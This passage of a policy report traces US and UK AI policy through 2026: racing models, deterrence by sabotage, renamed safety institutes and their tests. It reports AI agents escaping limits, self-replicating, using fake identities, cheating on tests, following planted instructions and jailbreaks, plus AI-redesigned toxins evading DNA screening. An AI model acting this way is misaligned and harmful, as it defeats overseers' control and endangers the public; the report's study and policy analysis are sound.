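The AGI recommendation doesn't mention alignment or loss of control, and it doesn't make the funding conditional on safety tests. The commissioners did not raise either issue when they compared the two countries' AI industries. They discussed safety mainly as a subject for diplomacy and as a problem for the Chinese armed forces.

On diplomacy, the USCC listed China's attendance at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi's agreement that month to hold talks on AI risk, and the closed meeting in Geneva in May 2024. It called this engagement "surface-level" because China avoided firm commitments on military AI.

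The commissioners noted that the People's Liberation Army has no data from recent wars of its own, so a model trained to advise its commanders might give them false assessments. An enemy could also poison the training data. Experts from both countries feared that AI advice would make leaders decide too hastily in a crisis. The commissioners thought these worries might make Chinese leaders more cautious about relying on AI.

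An American system built in a hurry could have the same faults. NSCAI had also overlooked this in 2019, when its examples of recklessness were Chinese and Russian, but it had at least proposed tests for American systems.

### From AGI to robots, quantum computers and open models

The USCC's later annual reports are a fair test of how much it cared about this recommendation, and in 2025 it focused on other matters. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to merge several offices that enforce export controls and sanctions, including one from the State Department bureau that had paid for Gladstone's report, into one agency. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commission wanted a sweeping effort to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI, and predicted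 that whoever led in them would control the encryption of the digital economy.

The commission also wanted action against Chinese humanoid robots and unmanned systems, which it called "the physical embodiment of artificial intelligence". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, the commission recommended an inquiry into dumping, American leadership in setting international standards, and tighter export controls. These are mostly trade measures, although technical standards could also make the robots safer.

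The USCC's March 2026 working paper *Two Loops* repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts, but mainly argues that China could gain an advantage through open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release these models, and factories that use them produce industrial data that helps improve later systems. Open models also need less computing power to use, so limits on chips may not stop China from gaining this advantage. On this view, the contest has no single endpoint, which weakens the case for one giant project to reach AGI first.

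The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18 with a chapter on China's attempt to control the "AI stack", meaning everything from chips to finished models. The commission's chair and vice chair, Randall Schriver and Mike Kuiken, had both voted for the 2024 report. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the 30 new recommendations and mentions no AGI programme. One recommendation would require exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China don't use up manufacturing capacity that American customers need.

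Another recommendation is closer to AI safety. According to Radio Free Asia, anyone who wanted to use a Chinese open-weight model in critical infrastructure, national security work or applications with sensitive personal data would need an independent assessment and a permit that expires. Sellers would also have to disclose more about where a model came from. The commission was worried about leaked data and cyberattacks, so these are security assessments, though a thorough one might also find a model that misbehaves even though no one has tampered with it. An American model used for the same purpose would not need an assessment. That exemption makes sense if the danger is a Chinese backdoor, but it leaves out misaligned American models, which are also dangerous.

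### How a race can reduce safety

The main objection to the 2024 proposal is that developers in a race have a reason to skimp on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had modeled this incentive mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team *i* has a capability *cᵢ*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

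*cᵢ* − *sᵢ*

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team therefore doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses complete safety, its score is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The other team can beat that with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning this way is worth almost 0.8 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5, so it cuts its safety and overtakes. The leader then has to cut its own safety.

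The leader is secure only when the other team no longer gains by overtaking. With a lead of Δ = *c*₁ − *c*₂, the second team must choose a safety level below *s*₁ − Δ to win, and it will do so if that is worth more to it than (1 − *e*)*s*₁. The highest safety level the leader can afford is therefore

*s*₁ = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

Here that is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety level can be only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity at 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe, because the other team would rather lose than take the risk.

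The results also depend on the number of teams and what they know. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from the model when μ is 1, averaged over all the teams' possible capabilities.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
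| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger, since the leader is likely to have a closer rival. But when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, an extra team reduces the danger, because the winner is more likely to be capable enough to take more precautions and still win. Danger also falls if skill varies more between teams. When μ rises from 1 to 2, the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams with enmity at 1 falls from 67% to 42%.

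Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information adds to the danger. A team that knows nothing has an average chance of winning and little reason to gamble, while a team that knows it is weak has to gamble to win at all. Their summary, that more knowledge means more danger, is true when teams go from knowing nothing to knowing either their own capability or everyone's. But at moderate enmity, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader who can see a big lead has less reason to gamble.

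### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of an American project can draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula, because if safety is limited by Δ/*e*, a bigger lead allows more safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), published five months before the USCC's report. He thought that having a lead of two years rather than two months might determine whether developers had time to make superintelligence safe, and he expected the government to take over the effort.

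To illustrate how a national programme might affect safety, suppose the United States starts with a lead of 0.3 and enmity is 0.5 (both figures are invented). It can then maintain a safety level of 0.6.

| What happens | Lead | Enmity | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| The programme extends the lead and China stays calm | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| The programme extends the lead but alarms China | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
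| China is alarmed and matches the programme | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

Much depends on how China would respond. China would find it hard to stay calm about a programme whose official purpose was "racing", which is a reason to doubt the second row. But if China was going to start a crash programme whatever the United States did, restraint would only have reduced the American lead.

A country that wants time for safety work needs good security first, because it loses its lead in AI as soon as a spy copies the leading model's weights. The commissioners had warned about Chinese access to American technology through cloud services and open models, but their AGI recommendation didn't require the companies to protect their weights.

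The argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead to slow down. In the model it always does, because each team knows and fears its own chance of causing a disaster. A real project might underestimate the danger, or its managers might try to extend a two-year lead to three. Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of the lead for safety work, and an act of Congress could have required that. The USCC asked only for the lead, so its proposal left out the safety work that might have justified the drawbacks of a race.

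Estimates of the lead were also unreliable. The commissioners had collected figures ranging from rough equality to more than two years. A developer who believes the lead is over two years may pause for safety work and be overtaken, while one who believes there is almost no lead will be afraid to pause.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 NSCAI's former chairman, Eric Schmidt, argued against an AGI race of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Four years earlier, his commission had told Americans not to "shy away" from working towards general AI. Schmidt wrote the paper with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and the Pentagon.

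Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop an American project to build superintelligence, whether or not the United States could control the result. The United States might use a superintelligence it controlled to disable China's nuclear forces or dominate China in some other way, while one it could not control might destroy China along with everyone else. Chinese leaders' fear would peak when AI systems began to do AI research by themselves, because each generation could then quickly build a better one and a small lead might become permanent.

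Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that nobody could hide such a project. It would need enormous data centres and power supplies, which satellites can see, and a large staff, from which a rival could recruit spies. The original Manhattan Project had Soviet spies in it even though the Army guarded it far more closely than any AI company guards its laboratories. A rival that found out could hack the computers, damage the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. They concluded that supporters of a Manhattan Project were counting on China to wait, which it would probably not do.

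"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a stand-off in which each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that this is already roughly the situation and that governments should make it more stable. It recommends that states tell each other which projects would provoke a response, build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and perhaps allow inspections.

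The rest of the strategy is more conventional. Governments would track advanced chips and guard model weights to keep both from terrorists, and the United States would make more of its own chips in case it lost access to Taiwan's. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the United States to compete with China in most uses of AI, including military ones, and to avoid only a sudden bid for superintelligence.

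*Superintelligence Strategy* was more convincing than the USCC about how China would react, but its own proposal, MAIM, is weaker. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, and analysts at the research organisation RAND were among those who doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate after it happens, and everybody would notice the attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on what its spies think is happening inside a data centre. AI research advances by small steps, so it is hard to say which step justifies sabotage.

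A threat of sabotage is also credible only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose Chinese leaders value stopping an American project at 100 and put the harm to China from attempting a strike, including the risk of war, at 40. They will strike only if they think the chance of success is above 40%. If the project is at one site and a strike there has an 80% chance of success, the threat is credible. If the project is spread over five sites, any one of which could finish it, all five strikes must succeed. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is too low for the threat to be credible. Developers who fear sabotage therefore have a reason to disperse and hide their work, and better algorithms make this easier by reducing the computing power they need.

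The threat could also make AI less safe. An intruder who corrupts a training run may damage the model's safeguards without stopping the run or alerting the model's owner. A government that expects an attack may also hurry to finish before one comes.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence has never needed perfect information. Cold War governments were often vague about what would make them use nuclear weapons, and that vagueness encouraged caution. Threats of cyberattack are also much easier to make credible than threats of nuclear war. MAIM is probably more useful as a warning about what rivals might do than as a system to rely on, and the recommendations about talking to China and guarding model weights would be sensible even if deterrence were impossible.

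### NSCAI's private successor

When NSCAI closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became head of SCSP. SCSP is private, so no law limits what it may study and Congress doesn't have to receive its reports.

SCSP has pursued NSCAI's interest in competition much more than the concerns of its chapter on justified confidence. *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), which SCSP published two months after the USCC's AGI proposal, is a scorecard of who is ahead in each technology. The programmes SCSP was advertising in December 2026 covered the future of work, robotics, quantum technology and fusion power, and none was specifically about AI safety. That month SCSP published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the report of a task force on jobs that it ran with the chip maker Nvidia. The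 report's proposals are meant to widen opportunity, help workers through disruption and make the country more competitive. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so it has an obvious interest in the proposals on competitiveness.

SCSP's most direct work on AI risk came earlier, in November 2023, when it and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published a framework for identifying "highly consequential" uses of AI. Regulators would estimate the likelihood and size of a use's harms and benefits, and concentrate on the uses with the highest stakes. This is a sensible way for a small agency to allocate its limited time. The framework also includes the harm of not using AI, as NSCAI had in 2019.

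Ranking AI systems by their use works less well for general-purpose agents. An agent that compiles a monthly report on grants would rank as low-stakes, so no regulator would examine it until after it had done harm, for example by breaking into another agency's files. The danger from such an agent depends on its capabilities and access as well as its task. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were concerned with this kind of general capability, so their paper took the subject further than the organisation Schmidt had founded to study it.

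### AI and biology

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025. Congress had created the commission through the defence act for fiscal 2022. Unlike NSCAI, it included serving members of Congress, including its chairman, Senator Todd Young of Indiana.

The biotechnology commission's main argument was close to the USCC's. The commissioners wrote that China had made biotechnology a priority for twenty years and that the United States had about three years to respond. They expected a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology and feared that the United States would never catch up if China reached it first. They asked for at least $15 billion over five years and a new White House office to coordinate policy.

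The report treats AI mostly as a source of progress. A model trained on enough proteins and genomes can help researchers design a new drug or an enzyme that breaks down waste. The commissioners wanted the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource, collecting more of it in a form that AI can use and keeping it away from China. The USCC had made a similar point in 2024. It found that Chinese companies' work in genomics gave them access to important data, and it asked Congress to require prior approval for Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies.

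The same tools can help someone make a weapon in two ways. A chatbot can explain laboratory methods to a person without much training, which increases the number of people who could try. A biological design tool, which proposes new proteins or genetic sequences, is mainly useful to experts, but it might help them make something worse than anything in nature. NSCEB's staff had drawn this distinction in papers on AI and biology before the final report. The two dangers need different remedies. A company can train a chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens, but this doesn't work for a design tool, which doesn't answer questions in conversation and which researchers often publish for anyone to download.

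Biologists distinguish biosafety, which means preventing accidents such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, from biosecurity, which means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. The commissioners called for research that is "safe, secure, and responsible", which covers both. But on AI they dealt mostly with people who might misuse it and with a rival state that might get ahead, which are security problems by the adversary test. Their plan included little about AI systems that might damage a biological experiment or design something harmful without being asked, which would be safety problems.

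One of the safeguards they supported is screening by companies that make DNA to order. Someone with a dangerous sequence on a computer still needs the physical DNA, which most laboratories buy. The company compares each order with a list of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. This works no matter which AI model the customer used.

AI has made the comparison harder. Someone can use a design tool to change most of a toxin's sequence while trying to keep its shape and effect, so that the order no longer resembles anything on the list. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this with tens of thousands of redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins and reported the results in *Science* in October 2025. Existing screening software missed many of them. Its makers then updated it, and it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. One of the researchers,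 Eric Horvitz, had served on NSCAI.

A 3% gap sounds small, but a determined customer can try again. If each version has a 3% chance of getting through, independently of the others, then at least one of 20 versions gets through with a probability of

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Companies therefore need to check the customer as well as the sequence. Somebody whose first few orders set off an alarm should not be able to place the next seventeen, either with the same company or with a competitor that doesn't know about the alarm. The law would have to require companies to share such warnings, because a company that reports a suspicious customer bears the cost while its competitors get much of the benefit.

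## 2023 to 2026: the safety institutes in Britain and the United States become security bodies

DNA screening can restrict what an attacker buys, but finding out how much a chatbot helps an attacker requires testing the chatbot. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each founded an institute to run such tests. Both governments called theirs the AI Safety Institute, but by October 2026 neither institute had "safety" in its name.

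### What each institute was meant to test

In 2023, AI companies knew far more than any government about what their models could do. The British government gave £100 million to a task force meant to catch up, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park that November. The institute was not a regulator and needed a company's consent to test an unreleased model.

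Its founding plan named four subjects for testing: abilities that people could misuse, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons; effects on society, including bias; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of control. Under loss of control, the plan mentioned models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to attempts to stop them.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in the same week. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, its standards agency, and asked it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-made content. Biden's 2024 memorandum added tests of whether models could act maliciously on their own.

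The two institutes worked closely together, and in late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and the ability to write software and do AI research. The research tests have some bearing on loss of control, because a model that can do AI research could help to build its successor. But the American institute's main guidance for developers, issued in two drafts, was about managing the risk of misuse. Misuse already took up most of that institute's published work before the renamings, so they did not shift its focus from misaligned AI to criminals and spies.

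### Britain drops "safety" and keeps the subject

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation would paralyse a promising technology. Kyle justified the change by saying the institute should protect citizens from people who would use AI against them, and he listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

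Kyle dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. He added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and promised that the institute would work more closely with the government's defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Those bodies gained influence over what the institute studies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected to dropping the work on bias.

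Kyle also said the institute's work would not change. Its work on bias did change, but its work on loss of control largely continued as before. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits self-replication into steps. A model has to obtain a copy of its own weights, acquire money and computing power, install itself on new machines and keep running there. The best models of the time could do many of these steps but struggled with some of the hardest, such as passing a cloud company's identity checks.

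That obstacle may be weakening. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions a report by the British institute in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities". How worrying this is depends on what the testers had asked the model to do, but a unit concerned only with fraudsters would be unlikely to look for such behaviour.

The institute's research agenda of May 2025 covered autonomous systems, control of models that might be misaligned, and alignment itself, as well as cyber and chemical misuse. The institute has since given grants for alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, led its research both before and after Kyle's announcement, and it employed more than a hundred technical staff.

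The British government was still funding research on loss of control nearly two years after the institute was renamed. The best and most recent evidence is the institute's December 2026 report that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Better monitoring can catch criminals too, but the report is mainly about whether people can tell what a model is doing when nobody has told it to misbehave, which is a question about loss of control.

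### Washington changes the name twice

The American change went further than the British one. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then gave the centre a list of tasks in which national security is the main reason for testing.

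Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told it to compare American and foreign AI systems, follow the state of international competition, and look for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. His list of tasks does not contain the word "safety" or mention bias, alignment or loss of control.

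The list does not include the same search in American models. Covert behaviour can emerge in any country's models without anyone planting it, so the list has the same gap as the USCC's later proposal on Chinese open models.

Industry gained the most influence in 2025. The centre became companies' main point of contact in the government, and Lutnick told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This put the centre in an awkward position, because any serious fault it found in an American model would give foreign regulators an argument for the rules it was supposed to resist.

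By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of that name gives no reason for the change. Its task list repeats Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and leaves out the same things.

The centre's new name probably includes "super intelligence" just because President Trump prefers the term. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old topic page on AI under a new title, and the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* uses the phrase for school lessons and data-centre permits. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than the best human experts, but the new name doesn't mean that the centre has started to study such systems.

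### What the American centre has published

NIST's list of the centre's publications shows what the centre does better than the centre's name. The table groups the main publications by subject and leaves out most of the guidance on statistics and testing methods.

| Subject | Before June 2025 | June 2025 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Two drafts of guidance on misuse; tests of biological and cyber abilities with Britain | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift" |
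| Attacks on AI systems | Research on hijacking agents | Security work with American developers; research on competitions to attack models |
| Chinese models | None | Assessments of DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| Models that defy instructions | Limited tests of software and AI research skills | Research on cheating in tests; guidance on "control incidents" |

The clearest addition to the centre's work is the testing of Chinese models. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, the centre tried to hijack agents by planting malicious instructions in what they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. When the centre used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared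 with 8% for the American models.

A company choosing a model would want to know the centre's test results. But the centre also has the job of promoting American AI, so outsiders need enough detail to repeat the tests. The tests measure how well a model resists attackers and abusive users, and a model could resist both while pursuing a goal its developer never intended.

"Uplift" is the extra help that an AI system gives somebody who is trying to do harm. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring it on November 24 and asked for comments by February 22, 2027. In a simple trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with ordinary tools. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the groups' success rates, then

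uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Suppose 12 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 50 succeed without it (invented figures). The uplift is 24% − 12%, or 12 percentage points, and the success rate has doubled. But its standard error is

√(0.24 × 0.76/50 + 0.12 × 0.88/50) ≈ 7.6 points

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 27 points. The trial can't rule out that the model made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 5 to 19 points. Trials of that size are expensive, especially if the task takes weeks in a laboratory, and a small centre can't run many of them. By the time it finished one, the developer might have released a better model.

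Uplift measures misuse by comparing what people can do with and without the model. It can't detect a model that acts against the people using it. The centre's work on cheating is more relevant to that risk. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* refers to a December 2025 write-up on how models cheat in tests of their abilities as agents. For example, a model that has to break into a practice system might look up a published solution. This resembles the reward hacking that NSCAI described in 2020. The centre treated cheating largely as a measurement problem because it makes test scores unreliable, but the same behaviour in real use would be a safety problem.

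### Loss of control returns as an "incident"

In October 2026 the American centre came much closer to the subject Lutnick had left out. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives developers ten voluntary practices for handling agents that do not act as intended during training or testing. NSA (2026) announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center had contributed to the document.

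The guidance, which two security agencies helped to write, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This definition is almost the same as the adversary test for safety.

The definition does not cover the agent that broke into a personnel database if an attacker hijacked it or its operator ordered the break-in. It can cover the agent if it read a vague instruction too broadly or pursued a goal of its own. Including both of these cases is sensible, because responders may need weeks to tell them apart, and the agent's own explanation may be false.

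The ten practices follow the usual stages of cybersecurity. A developer first sets technical limits and prepares its staff, then watches for unexpected activity and checks that the monitors are secure. If an agent breaks out, the developer collects evidence, shuts the activity down, and strengthens containment before letting the agent run again. The developer also tells the affected parties and the government, and shares information publicly.

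Some of these steps can conflict. Shutting an agent down at once limits the damage but may destroy evidence of why it misbehaved. Letting it run for another hour might reveal more, but at the risk of further harm to the owners of the computers it has reached. The choice is easier for a developer that has kept good logs, which is one reason to prepare before an incident.

Reporting is the weakest part of the guidance because it is voluntary, so a company that wanted to keep an incident quiet could ignore it without breaking any rule. Irwin's newsletter led with a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had broken into a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without making it public.

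Incidents like that one help explain why the subject came back. Lutnick had asked for "demonstrable" risks, and by autumn 2026 loss of control in this limited sense was easy to demonstrate. NIST's cybersecurity programme had also taken up the issue. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting at which more than 400 people discussed attacks on AI systems together with misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

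### Whether the security label protects safety work

The renamings may have given safety research political cover. An official who dislikes talk of AI safety may still want to know whether an agent can break out of a test environment if the escape is described as a security incident. The British institute's continued work on control and the American guidance of October 2026 both fit this interpretation. The security label may also have helped in Congress. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that members of both parties introduced bills to give CAISI a basis in law, and that the House committee on China saw a role for it in preparing for risks from Chinese AI.

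On the other reading, the security label narrows the work to misuse. A security agency looks for an adversary, so it funds research on spies, criminals and Chinese software, and misalignment gets attention only after an agent has done damage. The American task list strongly supports this reading. Waiting for incidents is a poor way to study a danger that, at its worst, might leave no one able to respond. A model that behaves well until it has enough power would also produce no incidents to investigate.

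The British case better supports the first reading and the American case the second, though the two aren't equally informative. The British institute had a large budget and researchers who already worked on alignment, so it could add a team on crime without giving up much other work. The American centre had far fewer resources, and each new assessment of a Chinese model took staff time that could have gone to other work. With more money, it might have been able to do both the assessments and the other work.

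The security label brings more secrecy, a drawback that neither reading covers. Safety researchers publish their tests so that others can find mistakes in them, but security agencies have good reasons to keep some results from attackers. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) relays a newspaper report that the administration told the American centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

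After the order, the centre still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, some joint work with the British institute, and the guidance on incidents and uplift. But outsiders could no longer rely on it for an independent public account of the leading models. Although details of how to misuse a model should stay private, a finding that its safeguards are weak, or that it often disobeys its operator, could usually be published without those details.

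### Reporting to the White House

The centre also lost much of its leadership in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, then ran both. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the centre's first change of name "more than cosmetic" and wrote that Fall's departure came at a delicate moment for federal policy.

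Meanwhile the White House was taking a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that in about April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

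In November Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. Critics worried that political appointees might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

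Both sides have a point. Although the former officials were anonymous, their account is consistent with the one Reuters had relayed a month earlier. But the centre was never independent in the way a court is, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss. Having it report to a different political appointee need not change its test results. If a model turned out to be dangerous, its testers would need to reach someone with the power to act, and a small office inside NIST might struggle to do that.

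But with an informal reporting line, nobody outside can tell who gave an instruction or whether a report changed on its way up. Publication used to provide some protection, because an official who altered a finding would have to defend the altered version in public. With fewer public reports, the new arrangement is more worrying than it would have been in 2024. In August, Congress started asking why the reports had stopped.

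The White House had also not released its voluntary framework for testing frontier models by September 10, although it had finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders who learned that a model had passed its tests therefore could not know what the tests required.

### Proposals for a stronger centre

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. It has tried to make this money go further by borrowing staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join as federal staff, as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations. Borrowed staff help with particular projects, but a guest researcher who returns to a university after a year takes a lot of knowledge with them.

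The FAS memo, written after the first renaming, proposes a much larger body called "CAISI+". It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would test for deception and power-seeking as well as weapons risks, and fund research on alignment and control. The proposal would therefore restore much of what Lutnick's list omits, under a title that includes "reliability and security".

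Much of the set-up effort would go into a secure computing site. Some tests require the model's weights, because testers may need to retrain the model or examine its internal workings. Access to the weights matters most when a model recognises tests, since its answers alone won't reveal that it does. But a government building that holds the weights of several companies' best models would be a prime target for foreign spies. The memo calls for a site, cut off from other networks, that could withstand an attack by a hostile state. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. Protecting the chips would be harder than buying them. If the government can't build such a site in time, the memo says the centre should not hold the weights at all.

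The memo also proposes a law making the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risk, with the right to add urgent warnings to the president's daily intelligence briefing. This would also bring the centre closer to the White House, but on better terms than the informal arrangement of 2026, which mainly helps officials manage bad news from testers. A legal right to warn the president would help testers deliver that news. The president could still choose a director who would not raise concerns, so the memo's proposals for annual reports to Congress and an outside review after three years are just as important.

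*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, proposes changes that an administration could make more quickly. It recommends that the government name the centre as its lead agency on AI risks and fund it properly. The paper accepts the Trump administration's preference for innovation, and argues that a disaster would harm the industry more than sensible preparation would, just as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl harmed nuclear power. NSCAI made a similar argument for testing in 2021, and both arguments are weaker for failures that nobody notices.

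Egan and colleagues cite figures showing that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were likely to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. The centre's budget is about 0.003% of that. It can't match the companies' expertise, so it depends on what they choose to disclose. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to become less reliable the more the companies stand to lose by it. They therefore want legal protection for employees who report dangers, and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing fails.

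The FAS memo is similarly cautious about compulsion, and asks the White House to study which new powers the centre might need. Both proposals might have been stronger if they had named the event that would trigger compulsory testing, such as a developer refusing access to a model or concealing an incident. Without a trigger, each new failure to disclose can lead to another study. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That backing is useful, but a developer risks little by supporting a tester that can't block a release.

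## 2018 to 2026: where safety research and defence priorities meet and conflict

Testers at the British and American institutes depend on methods that other researchers develop. Defence and intelligence agencies pay for some of that research, because an army needs to know whether someone has tampered with its software and how the software will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Alignment researchers want to know much the same about models that nobody has tampered with. Both groups want models that withstand attack, and they want ways to find hidden backdoors, understand what happens inside a model, and reliably measure what it can do.

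### Robustness to attack

Someone can fool an image-recognition program by changing its input in ways that wouldn't fool a person. DARPA, the Pentagon's main research agency, gave the example of a self-driving car's software that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign (DARPA, 2019).

A very simple program illustrates why such attacks work. Suppose it multiplies each input *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ*, adds up the results and decides according to whether the total is positive. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does best to push every input in the direction that moves the total the same way. This shifts the total by

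ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|)

With 100,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, an attacker can shift the total by 10. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in a similar way, so a network that performs well under random noise may still fail against an attacker.

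In 2019 DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against broad classes of attack, because existing defences guarded only against particular attacks that their designers had defined in advance. DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that needed less and less knowledge of the target and became better at defeating defences. Many defences were weaker than they appeared. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and bypassed six completely and one partially.

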